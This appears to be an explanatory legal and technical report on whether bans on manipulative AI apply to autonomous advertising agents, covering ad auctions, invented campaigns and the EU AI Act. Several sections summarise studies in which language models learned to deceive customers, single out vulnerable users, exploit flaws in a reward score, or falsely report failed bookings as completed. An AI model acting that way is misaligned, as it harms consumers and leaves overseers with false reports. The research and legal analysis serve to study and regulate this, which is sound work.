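# Do legal bans on manipulative AI techniques apply to autonomous advertising systems?

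## What are autonomous ad systems, and which laws against manipulation might cover them?

An autonomous ad system is software that takes a commercial goal, such as selling a product or signing up borrowers, and chooses some or all of a campaign's audiences, bids, budgets and wording, adjusting them as results come in. Meta, Google and Amazon have offered simpler versions for years. Since about 2025, they and many smaller firms have added agents built on language models, which can plan a campaign and operate the advertising tools. Most laws against manipulating consumers predate these agents, and legislators wrote them with human sellers in mind. The newest, the EU's AI Act, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. It is unclear how far any of these laws applies to software that produces a misleading ad by trial and error when nobody asked for one. Much depends on how companies buy ads, how the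 software adjusts them, and how much of this a person sees.

### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser may hire an agency to plan its campaign, and either of them may rent software from a tool vendor to write the ads or buy the space. Platforms sell the space. Meta sells it in Facebook and Instagram feeds, Google beside search results, and Amazon on its shop pages and in streaming television. Advertisers and publishers once arranged most ad sales directly. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, traces the shift to "programmatic" advertising, in which computers trade each ad space separately as the page loads.

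The usual mechanism is an auction. When someone opens an app, the platform gathers candidate ads, estimates for each one how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, and shows the winner. Real auctions add corrections for ad quality and much else, but in simplified form the bid for a single showing is

$$\text{bid} = p \times v$$

where $v$ is what the advertiser will pay for a sale and $p$ is the predicted probability that this person, shown this ad, will buy. A shop that will pay 10 euros for a sale bids 3 cents to reach somebody with a $p$ of 0.003 and 9 cents for somebody with a $p$ of 0.009. Its ads therefore flow towards whoever the model rates most likely to respond. Why they are likely to respond has no place in the formula.

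People cannot supervise each of these choices. An auction has to finish within 100 milliseconds, according to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), a guide from the advertising trade site PPC Land. On Meta's platforms, a retrieval system called Andromeda narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands, which a second model then ranks.

### The optimisation loop

A slower loop runs around the auction. Someone sets a goal, and the software tries different ads on different people, gets the results, and moves money to whatever worked. The loop repeats until the budget runs out.

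Meta's Advantage+, a family of automated settings and campaign types, is a good example because its workings are fairly well documented. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some text and images, and the system picks who sees which version, where, and at what price. If the advertiser also describes the customers it wants, the software treats most of that description as a suggestion; location and minimum age are the practical limits. When Meta launched the shopping version in 2022, it advertised automatic testing of up to 150 combinations of creative material and reported a 12% lower cost per purchase than in advertisers' ordinary campaigns, across 15 experiments. That figure comes from the product's seller, though a reduction in cost is easy to believe.

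In an invented example, a clothing shop advertises a 60-euro jacket and pays 10 euros per thousand showings. The software shows two versions of the ad 50,000 times each, at 500 euros per version. Version A produces 100 sales and version B produces 150, a difference too large to attribute to luck. Each sale therefore cost 5 euros in advertising with A and about 3.33 with B. The software then spends 900 of the next 1,000 euros on B and the other 100 on A, in case the first result was a fluke or tastes change. If the rates hold, the shop gets 290 sales, compared with 250 from an even split.

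Suppose B won either because its photograph showed the fabric better or because it falsely told people that only two jackets were left. The showings, clicks, sales and cost are the same in both cases, so the loop has no basis for favouring the honest version unless somebody adds another signal, such as refunds, complaints or a check on the wording. Similarly, if people in one postcode buy twice as often, the loop shifts spending towards them, whether they like jackets or are easier to pressure. A loop like this can therefore drift towards deception or pressure, and the next section looks at the evidence on how often real systems do.

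### Three degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of products. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes layers of prediction, generation and agents. Roughly the same division is useful for the law because each layer takes a different decision away from the advertiser.

Bidding and delivery algorithms are the oldest layer. A person writes the ad and sets the budget, and the software chooses the recipients and the price. Such software can't invent a false claim, but it can find the people on whom a given claim works best. According to Rijo, Meta once used the name "Advantage" for features that widen a setting a human has chosen, and "Advantage+" for features that replace the choice. In January 2025, Meta also removed "detailed targeting exclusions", which let advertisers keep ads away from people with particular interests or characteristics, and cited 22% better performance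 without them.

Generators write and test the ads themselves. Amazon Ads' *Transform campaign and asset development with Creative Agent* (2025) presents one such product as a "creative partner and strategist" for advertisers. Tests are no longer limited to images that someone in the marketing department has looked at. The software can produce a new claim, measure whether it sells, and produce more like it if it does.

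A campaign agent is a system built on a language model that runs the whole advertising process, planning in steps and operating the advertising tools without a person approving each action. It might read the sales figures on Monday, decide that a younger audience looks promising, write ads for that audience, move a third of the budget to them, and check the results on Tuesday. The ICO notes that the new systems still rely on existing advertising technology, so an agent's plan usually passes through the same delivery algorithms as other campaigns. When a campaign misleads people or singles out the desperate, the cause may be the agent's plan, the wording produced by a generator, the platform's choice of recipients, or a combination that no single company can see.

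### What is on sale, and where people still approve

Most vendors say that a human makes the final decision. An OECD working paper from February 2026 offers a four-level scale for testing that claim. At the lowest level, the system only recommends. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless somebody stops it, and at the highest, it acts alone. In August 2026, Rijo placed nearly every advertising deployment so far in the two lowest levels.

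Several ad platforms keep a human check on the changes that agents make to accounts. Google's Ask Advisor, an assistant in beta, suggests changes and carries them out once the advertiser agrees. According to its help page, the advertiser is responsible for checking the suggestions. Google says its Ads Advisor also waits for the advertiser's agreement. At X, software agents can use 23 advertising tools, ten of which change live accounts, but every campaign an agent creates starts paused. Amazon Ads has a tool that turns a single prompt into a complete campaign for products on its site, ready to launch after "review and approval".

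Approval at launch gives people only limited control, however. The person who approves a campaign sees a plan and perhaps a few sample ads, but nobody individually reviews the auctions and reallocations of money that follow. Amazon's recent products leave even more to the system. *Meta named a future that never came* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Amazon introduced its Ads Agent in November 2025, every campaign needed an advertiser's approval. By September 2026, Amazon had made the agent the main entry point to its whole advertising business. It also introduced Full-Funnel Campaigns, in which the advertiser specifies products, creative material and budget, and Amazon's AI runs the campaign and keeps optimising towards goals such as first-time customers (Shields, 2026, *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*). Experienced buyers can still take back control of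 targeting and bids through the advanced settings of a separate Amazon product.

Meta has gone furthest in opening its system to outside agents. On 29 April 2026 it began to let Claude, ChatGPT and other AI systems work directly in advertisers' accounts, where they could create and edit campaigns from the first day; the equivalent connections at Amazon and Google had started out mainly read-only, PPC Land reported. By July any compatible agent could connect. Meta's *Ads MCP Server*, the documentation for this connection, lists tools for running A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad, and "conversion lift studies", which compare people who saw an ad with similar people who did not. An agent can therefore run experiments and act on the results. Whether a person sees each change depends largely on how the advertiser or vendor has set up the agent. One vendor, Triple Whale, describes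 its product as an "autonomous AI operator" in a testimonial that Meta (2026) published, but this is sales language and weak evidence of how many customers let the product work unattended.

In October 2026, Meta announced that its own assistant would also be able to produce creative material, update targeting and change budgets, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*.

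The clearest exception to the rule of human approval, which came to light in October 2026, involved no agent. Meta's software added an illustration to an ad for the bookseller Bookshop.org without the bookseller's knowledge. Human designers had made the original ad, and an account update had switched on the generative feature that altered it. The digital agency Exverus described similar surprises, including translated text and new images, sometimes on campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes both cases, drawing on reporting by the trade magazine Adweek. They fall at the third level of the OECD's scale, where a system acts unless somebody intervenes, but the advertisers did not know there was a change to stop. Meta's new terms reportedly make advertisers answerable for the results anyway.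 A later section covers who is responsible in law.

Two industry protocols, both from late 2025, aim to let agents from different companies deal with each other. The Ad Context Protocol, or AdCP, launched on 15 October 2025 with backing from Yahoo, PubMatic and four other advertising technology firms. It gives agents a common language for finding ad space, buying it, building ads and activating audiences, according to the project's *AdCP* page. A buyer's agent can ask a publisher's agent what is available, receive an offer about a minute later, and place an order that may stay pending for days while somebody reviews it. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the protocol leaves this review to the publisher's discretion, but AdExchanger, another trade publication, reported that in practice large campaigns needed a human's approval and that, "for now", so did the creative material.

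The Agentic RTB Framework (ARTF) works inside the auction. The IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for the industry, released it on 13 November 2025 (The Current, 2025). An outside company packages its software for the firm that runs the auction, and that firm runs the package in its own data centre with no connection to the outside world. The package receives part of the information about an ad space and proposes changes, and the host's system decides which to apply (PPC Land). This automated check happens in the milliseconds that an auction allows, and it is unlikely to catch a misleading sentence or a cruel choice of audience unless somebody has built a filter for that.

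### The laws

Four laws matter most here, and only the first is specifically about AI.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Among other things, it prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only where the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

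In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices since 1938. Under a test added to the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which member states have had to apply since December 2007, forbids businesses from misleading or pressuring consumers, whatever technology they use. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a new regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, but the directive remains in force.

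The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, regulates online platforms. It restricts interface designs that deceive or manipulate users. It also bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data, or on any profiling of children.

### Three invented campaigns

The tests in these laws are abstract, and their results differ by type of misconduct. Three hypothetical advertisers illustrate the differences. Each sells to people in the EU and the United States and uses a campaign agent, and none asked for anything improper.

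The first is an online lender that offers 500-euro loans at high interest, repayable within a month. Its own engineers built the agent and set it to maximise funded loans while spending no more than 40 euros on advertising for each. The agent starts with a broad audience and within weeks finds that ads produce loans most cheaply late at night, in the last days before payday, in certain postcodes, and among people who have been reading about rent arrears. It moves the budget there. Nobody gave it data about anyone's finances, but the postcodes and reading habits are proxies, neutral-looking signals that stand in for a sensitive trait, here financial distress. Everything in the ads is true. The money arrives in ten minutes, and the interest rate is in the small print. The marketing manager receives a weekly report showing the number of loans and the advertising cost of each, and is pleased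 with it. Many of the borrowers cannot repay and take out a second loan to cover the first.

The second advertiser sells a herbal capsule for 35 euros a month and rents its agent from a software vendor. The agent's instructions are to increase subscriptions and to "comply with all applicable rules". Its first ads call the capsule part of a healthy routine, and they sell poorly. A variant about "healthy blood pressure" sells better, so the agent writes more ads like it. Some weeks later, the best-selling ad describes the capsule as a natural alternative to blood-pressure tablets. There is no evidence that the capsule lowers blood pressure. Nobody at the seller or the vendor has read the ad, and some people who believe it may stop taking their medicine.

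The third is the clothing shop with the 60-euro jacket. It uses its advertising platform's assistant, and during setup the owner ticked a box that lets the assistant apply its own suggestions. The assistant tests a product page with a ten-minute countdown to the end of the offer. Sales rise from two to three for every thousand showings of the ad, so the assistant keeps the countdown. The countdown is false because it restarts for each new visitor and the jacket still costs 60 euros after it runs out. Some buyers would have bought the jacket anyway, but others spent 60 euros on a jacket they would otherwise have forgotten about after closing the page.

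## Do systems that optimise ads learn to manipulate people?

The invented lender's drift towards people in financial distress takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a thousand showings of its ad cost 10 euros, whoever sees them. Then

$$\text{advertising cost per loan} = \frac{10\ \text{euros}}{\text{loans per thousand showings}}$$

At 10 euros per thousand showings, a lender spends 10 euros per loan on an ordinary audience that yields one loan per thousand showings, and 2.50 euros on a distressed audience that yields four. The agent can detect this difference by showing the ad 10,000 times to each audience, for 200 euros in total. That should produce about 10 loans from the ordinary audience and 40 from the distressed one, a gap too large to be chance. An agent that minimises cost per loan then moves the budget to the distressed audience, even if it has no information about distress.

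Other lenders may bid up the price of reaching distressed people, but that price would have to quadruple before the ordinary audience became as cheap. Giving the agent repayment data might help, but less than one would hope, because a borrower who takes out a second loan to cover the first appears in the data as one loan repaid and another sold.

However, the conclusion depends on made-up yields. In simulations, language models have repeatedly drifted towards deception or singled out vulnerable people when doing so was rewarded. The evidence from live campaigns is more limited. It shows that optimisation raises clicks and that dubious ads reach some groups more than others, but none of the studies discussed here documents a real campaign shifting from honest ads to manipulative ones.

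### Training models to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote competing pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by another language model, picked the pitch they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on its winning pitches. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o check each pitch against the product's description.

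El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from training on winning pitches alone and the second from training with text feedback. The 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran the check for deceptive marketing three times, and in two of those runs the rate was the same before and after training.

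The result was clearer when the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of biographies. The table shows the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product, before and after training with text feedback.

| Simulated customers | Before training (three runs) | After training (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1.76%, 2.54%, 2.54% | 2.73%, 2.54%, 2.54% |
| Demographic profiles | 2.15%, 2.34%, 2.83% | 3.22%, 3.52%, 4.00% |

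The misrepresentation rate rose in every run with demographic profiles. Qwen's results are harder to interpret. With the biographical customers, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after training on winning pitches, but its pitches hardly won more often, so the false claims can't have helped much.

In one example, a model trained with text feedback described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, whereas the capsule seller's agent has only a line about complying with the rules. The simulated customers could not check claims, though, and El and Zou point out that real customers have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication. When real people compared Llama's pitches from before and after training, they chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%),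 about the same margin as in the simulation. The training therefore made the pitches more appealing to people, but the comparison doesn't show whether the false claims contributed.

An increase of a third of a percentage point does little harm when software writes only one ad, but it can matter much more when an ad system writes many and spends most of the budget on the one that performs best. If 3 of 100 variants are false and one of those 3 sells best, the system may show it 90% of the time. People can then see false ads often even though the software rarely writes them.

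Other simulations have found similar results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), six language-model agents revised their strategies as they competed in 50 scenarios, and they gradually became more deceptive even where honest strategies still worked. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents deceived strategically in simulated deals, and warns that this could also happen in the real world when developers train agents to maximise financial gain.

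Market rules affect how much sellers deceive buyers, though. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated sellers under three kinds of pressure: higher platform fees, a price war and financial distress. Where buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations, dishonest sellers' share of profits was about 3% to 4% under all three. Adding "warrants", a form of seller's guarantee, brought deception close to zero under higher fees and financial distress, but was much less effective during the price war. The result still suggests that an optimiser will often avoid deception if it is penalised for it, and the ordinary advertising loop has no such penalty.

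### Finding the susceptible

The lender's ads are true, and its agent's misconduct is in choosing whom to target. The closest experiment to this case is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They retrained a version of Llama that had ordinary safety training, using several rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to act on the urge.

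The model learned to identify susceptible users from their background information. It encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The pattern persisted when the background text no longer said that these users were gullible. The lender's case closely resembles this one, with a funded loan in place of the thumbs-up, and a postcode and an article about rent arrears in place of the background information. Someone testing such a system on typical users would probably see nothing wrong.

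Safeguards only partly worked. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, the model's scores on safety tests improved but its harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In one where it didn't help, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it stopped doing this but learned to talk people out of the trip. If an advertiser screens its ads for false statements, its software could similarly turn to pressure or insinuation that the screen doesn't detect.

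All the users in this work were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They argue that a small share of real users probably does the same, and that this is enough for a system to learn the behaviour.

A model may not need training on sales to behave like this. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 existing models the role of a company's chat assistant. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which of two options a model recommended when it had no sales goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. One airline customer, who mentioned that money was extremely tight, had to choose between a 150-dollar voucher and a 420-dollar refund. The assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20 when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering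 how tight things are right now".

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed this option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. To isolate the effect of vulnerability, the researchers paired each customer who was short of money with an otherwise identical one who said money was no issue. The goal raised the rate at which the open models exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers. Customers who said they did not understand the subject were, if anything, slightly safer than those who understood it.

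The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, even when it was told it would earn points for success. Such behaviour is evidently avoidable, and a seller's choice of model may matter more than how it words the instructions. The customers' messages were scripted, and the two language models that judged the replies agreed only moderately on what counted as exploitation. But when the two judges agreed, their verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts 96% of the time.

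*DecepEval* (2026) gives evidence that incentives alone can change a model's conduct. The benchmark has 1,532 test cases set in 28 professional situations, each with a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement such as pressure or a reward. The inducements made every kind of deception tested more common across nine frontier models, including models that rarely deceived anyone in the neutral version. A campaign agent with a monthly sales target always works under an inducement.

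### Does it work on people?

A model that tries to manipulate people may not succeed. Jiang, Li and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 participants by Akbulut and colleagues (2026), in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. Experiments with human subjects are therefore also needed.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The experimenters secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of them picked one, hardly more than chance. Others talked to a chatbot built on one of five frontier models. Of these, 26.8% chose a sponsored book when the chatbot merely displayed those books first, and 61.2%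 did when it had instructions to persuade.

A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that may be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered it to 40.7%, but participants were then almost entirely unaware of the promotion, scoring 9.5% on the researchers' measure of how accurately they identified the promoted books.

The chatbots seldom needed to lie. Outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The techniques most closely associated with success were adding caveats about rival books and describing them flatly, which a check for false claims would mostly miss. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques.

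The experiment shows how strongly a model can steer people on request, but not that a model would learn to do so from sales figures or that the steering hurt anyone. Sponsorship was random, so the promoted books were presumably as good as the rest, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no more willing to give up their book for a dollar. Steering people towards high-interest loans or blood-pressure remedies could do more harm, and Salvi and colleagues say their results may not carry over to more serious purchases.

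Users can easily counter some of this steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two), removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. The exception was harmful sponsored products, where the bias remained. The remedy also requires the user to be talking to a chatbot and to suspect bias, so it doesn't help someone who sees the lender's ad while scrolling.

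### How much does personalisation add?

Evidence is mixed for the common fear that ads will manipulate people through messages tailored to each person's psychology. For *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had a language model and human writers produce ads for people high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. In a test with 400 people, the model's ads won 51.1% of the comparisons, which is a tie. In a second test with 800 people, the ads used general appeals, such as authority, popularity and scarcity, and the model's versions won 59.1%. Both tests compared a model with human writers, so they can't show how much tailoring itself adds.

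Other studies reviewed by Meguellati and colleagues found mixed results on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found that messages written by GPT-3 changed people's attitudes, but that tailored messages did only a little better than a good generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found limited average gains from matching GPT-4's political messages to the reader. But Matz and colleagues found in four studies that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones. Perhaps tailoring the words helps sometimes, usually by a modest amount. Much of this evidence concerns political opinions, which may be harder to change than choices about what to buy.

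None of this is much reassurance about the lender, because its agent shows everyone the same ad and gains by choosing who sees it. In the arithmetic above, the cost per loan falls by three quarters without any change in wording. Studies that measure average effects can also miss large effects on a few people. If tailoring or targeting has no effect on 98 people in 100 and a large effect on the other two, the average effect will be small, but an optimiser may find those two and spend the budget on them.

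### Evidence from live campaigns

Meta has trained an ad writer directly on clicks and tested it on real advertisers. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, began with about 7 million pairs of ads written by people. The two ads in a pair differed only in their text, and the team labelled the one with the higher click rate as better. From these pairs they trained a scoring model, and then trained the ad writer, AdLlama, to maximise

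$$r(x, y) - \beta\,\text{KL} - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

Here $x$ is the advertiser's original text, $y$ is AdLlama's rewrite, and $r$ is the rewrite's score for likely clicks. The KL term penalises AdLlama for moving far from the model it started as, and the last term penalises long ads. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these penalties. No term measures whether $y$ is true.

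For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated well-written ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The team measured only clicks, views and the number of ads and variants that advertisers created, so the result does not show whether the extra clicks came from clearer writing or from exaggeration. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run, a check that the capsule seller's agent lacks.

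When the team trained the model for too long, the score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive, because the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring. The team monitored the training and chose an earlier version to avoid this. Anyone who reads the ad can spot repetition, but a false claim about a capsule may read perfectly well, and only a checker who knows something about the capsule could catch it.

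Better writing can also raise click rates without manipulation. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) found in a field experiment on X that ads performed 7.0% better for each standard deviation increase in text quality, as rated by people. An optimiser rewarded for clicks will often simply learn to write well.

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) examined who sees harmful ads. Between November 2021 and September 2022, 132 Facebook users each spent three months with a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. The researchers classified 32,587 of these ads and asked participants which ones they disliked and why. Four categories stood out as problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads for things that Facebook prohibits, and ads on sensitive subjects such as gambling or weight loss. These categories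 made up 10% of the ads that the median participant saw, but more than 30% for some participants.

Older participants saw more deceptive ads and more clickbait, and Black participants also saw more clickbait. Advertisers had not necessarily chosen these audiences. They had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic ads, so any adult in the United States could have received them, and demographic skews persisted among untargeted ads. Ali and colleagues infer that Facebook's delivery algorithm played a significant part. The study used a small sample, covered only desktop computers and predates today's campaign agents. It also does not show why the algorithm delivered more of these ads to these groups, although higher predicted click rates are an obvious possible reason.

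In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or 16 billion dollars, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025). Meta also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. Meta banned an advertiser only if it was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspects below that threshold more for their ads, a practice known as a "penalty bid". Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025) adds that the platforms targeted scam ads at the users most likely to click on them.

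The penalty may have made that targeting narrower. In the simplified auction described earlier, a scammer who will pay 20 euros per victim bids 2 cents for someone with a 0.1% chance of responding and 8 cents for someone with a 0.4% chance. Suppose the penalty halves the value of those bids, to 1 cent and 4 cents, and the winning price is 1.5 cents. The scammer then reaches only the second person, so fewer people see the scam, but those who do are the most likely to fall for it.

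This is the closest thing to a real example of the lender's problem, at least in how the ads were delivered. Criminals wrote the ads, and the platform's software found people who would respond. The documents are not evidence that ad software invents scams, and a person who clicks on a scam may not be vulnerable in any lasting way.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams", and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months. That is a large improvement if it reflects fewer scams. But people report only the scams they recognise, so reports could also fall if the delivery system got better at finding people who believe the ads.

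## Is an ad optimiser an "AI system", and who answers for it?

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act cover only AI systems and bind only those who supply or use them. A campaign that singles out distressed borrowers or spreads a false health claim escapes these bans if the software behind it is too simple to count as AI. Most modern ad optimisers are complex enough to count. It is harder to decide which of the companies behind a campaign is responsible for it.

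### The definition

Under Article 3(1) of the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and pursues explicit or implicit objectives. It must also infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, which may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and these outputs must be able to affect the physical or virtual world. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each element. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

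The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people control entirely by hand, so an assistant that suggests a new budget and waits for the advertiser's click still meets it. Adaptiveness is optional because, under the Act's definition, a system "may" have it.

The inference requirement excludes more software. A system must have inferred, from data or from knowledge encoded by experts, how to produce its outputs, so software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify. The Commission also excludes some software that infers in a narrow way, such as a shop's sales forecast that averages past sales, or a dashboard that displays sales trends without recommending which products to promote. It also excludes systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, among which it names linear and logistic regression.

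### Three kinds of ad software

A bidder that pays 3 cents per showing, raises this to 9 cents in the last three days before payday, and stops when the budget runs out is not an AI system, because a person wrote every rule. This is so even though it runs unattended and could reach many of the same borrowers as the invented lender's agent. The same may be true of a program that always gives 90% of the budget to whichever ad has sold more. That rule is fixed, and the Commission counts trial-and-error strategies among the "classical heuristics" that it excludes. An optimisation loop can therefore give more of the budget to a false ad that sells better without being an AI system, although it usually buys its ads through a platform whose delivery model is an AI system.

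A learned delivery model predicts how people will respond from past responses. This is supervised learning, one of the techniques on the Commission's list. A platform might object that logistic regression was for years a standard way to predict clicks. It might also point to an example the Commission places outside the definition, a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. An ad platform also predicts demand and allocates something scarce.

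The comparison is weak for a system like Meta's. The Commission excludes software that adjusts itself to compute more efficiently, whereas an ad delivery model learns which people to choose. The objection might succeed for a small bidder that fits one logistic regression to a few variables. That would be an odd result, because such a bidder could still find the lender's distressed borrowers.

A campaign agent is the easiest case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI agents satisfy every element of the definition. For example, an agent adapts by remembering earlier results and influences its environment by operating other software. Human approval affects only the type of output. The clothing shop's assistant makes a recommendation when it proposes a countdown, but it makes decisions once the owner has ticked the box that applies suggestions automatically.

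Being an AI system has few consequences on its own. The Act's most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Nannini and colleagues place ad campaign management in a category that, by their account, carries only transparency duties under the AI Act. Article 5 is therefore the Act's main limit on how most ad agents persuade people.

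### Providers and deployers

Article 5 prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or "the Guidelines", explain all three. A company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU, whether free or for payment, and online access is enough. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use, or begins using one that it built for itself. "Use" covers everything afterwards, including unforeseeable misuse.

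A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which in the Guidelines means taking responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. One company can be both. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU receive the system's output.

The lender built and runs its own agent, so it is both provider and deployer. The capsule seller deploys an agent that its vendor provides, and the clothing shop deploys an assistant that its advertising platform provides.

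The Guidelines illustrate these roles mainly with face recognition and similar systems, so applying the roles to a longer advertising chain takes some interpretation. The table gives the most natural reading.

| Company | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, and of an AI system if it also sells a finished assistant | Article 5 covers systems, and a model becomes part of one when somebody adds an interface or tools |
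| Agent vendor | Provider | It develops the agent and sells it under its own name |
| Agency | Deployer, if it chooses the agent and decides how to run it | If it works under the advertiser's control, the advertiser remains the deployer |
| Advertiser | Deployer, and also provider if it built the agent | It decides to use the agent and sets the goal |
| Platform | Provider and deployer of its delivery system, and provider of any assistant it offers | It builds the delivery system and runs it in its own auctions |

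The agency's position is the least certain. An agency might run one agent for fifty clients, writing the instructions itself while each client sets a goal and a budget. The agency and the client then both have some authority over the agent, so both could be deployers. An agency that sells an ordinary ad agent under its own brand probably becomes its provider only if it commissioned the agent's development. Article 25 makes a company a provider for rebranding somebody else's system, but only if that system is high-risk.

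The Act gives some companies no role at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that outside firms often make the tools that agents rely on, and that the Act treats these firms as neither model providers nor system providers. A firm whose audience lists help the lender's agent find people in arrears could be in this position.

### Can a company shift the responsibility?

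Contracts can divide the cost of a violation between companies, but they probably can't change who the provider and deployer are. A Meta feature altered Bookshop.org's ad without the bookseller's knowledge, so Bookshop.org can hardly have taken responsibility for deploying it. Meta therefore looks like both provider and deployer, regardless of its new terms on advertisers' liability. The Guidelines similarly treat an employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions as breaking a different Article 5 ban, whether or not the provider's terms forbade that use.

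The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found in its report of 13 November 2026 that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility to an agent by having it handle or optimise its campaigns. The more an organisation automates, the more it needs to show that it understands and oversees the systems it builds, buys or uses. It also needs evidence about its suppliers' data and controls, and can't rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The lender's manager, who sees only the number of loans and the cost of each, would fall well short of this.

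The ICO's finding concerns UK data protection law, so it does not bind anyone applying the AI Act. It also covers only the use of personal information, and the capsule seller's claim would be false even if the ad were shown to everyone. However, the ICO reached its conclusion by applying existing law, with no special rule for agents. The AI Act should lead to the same result, since its providers and deployers are people and organisations, not software.

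### What providers must do in advance

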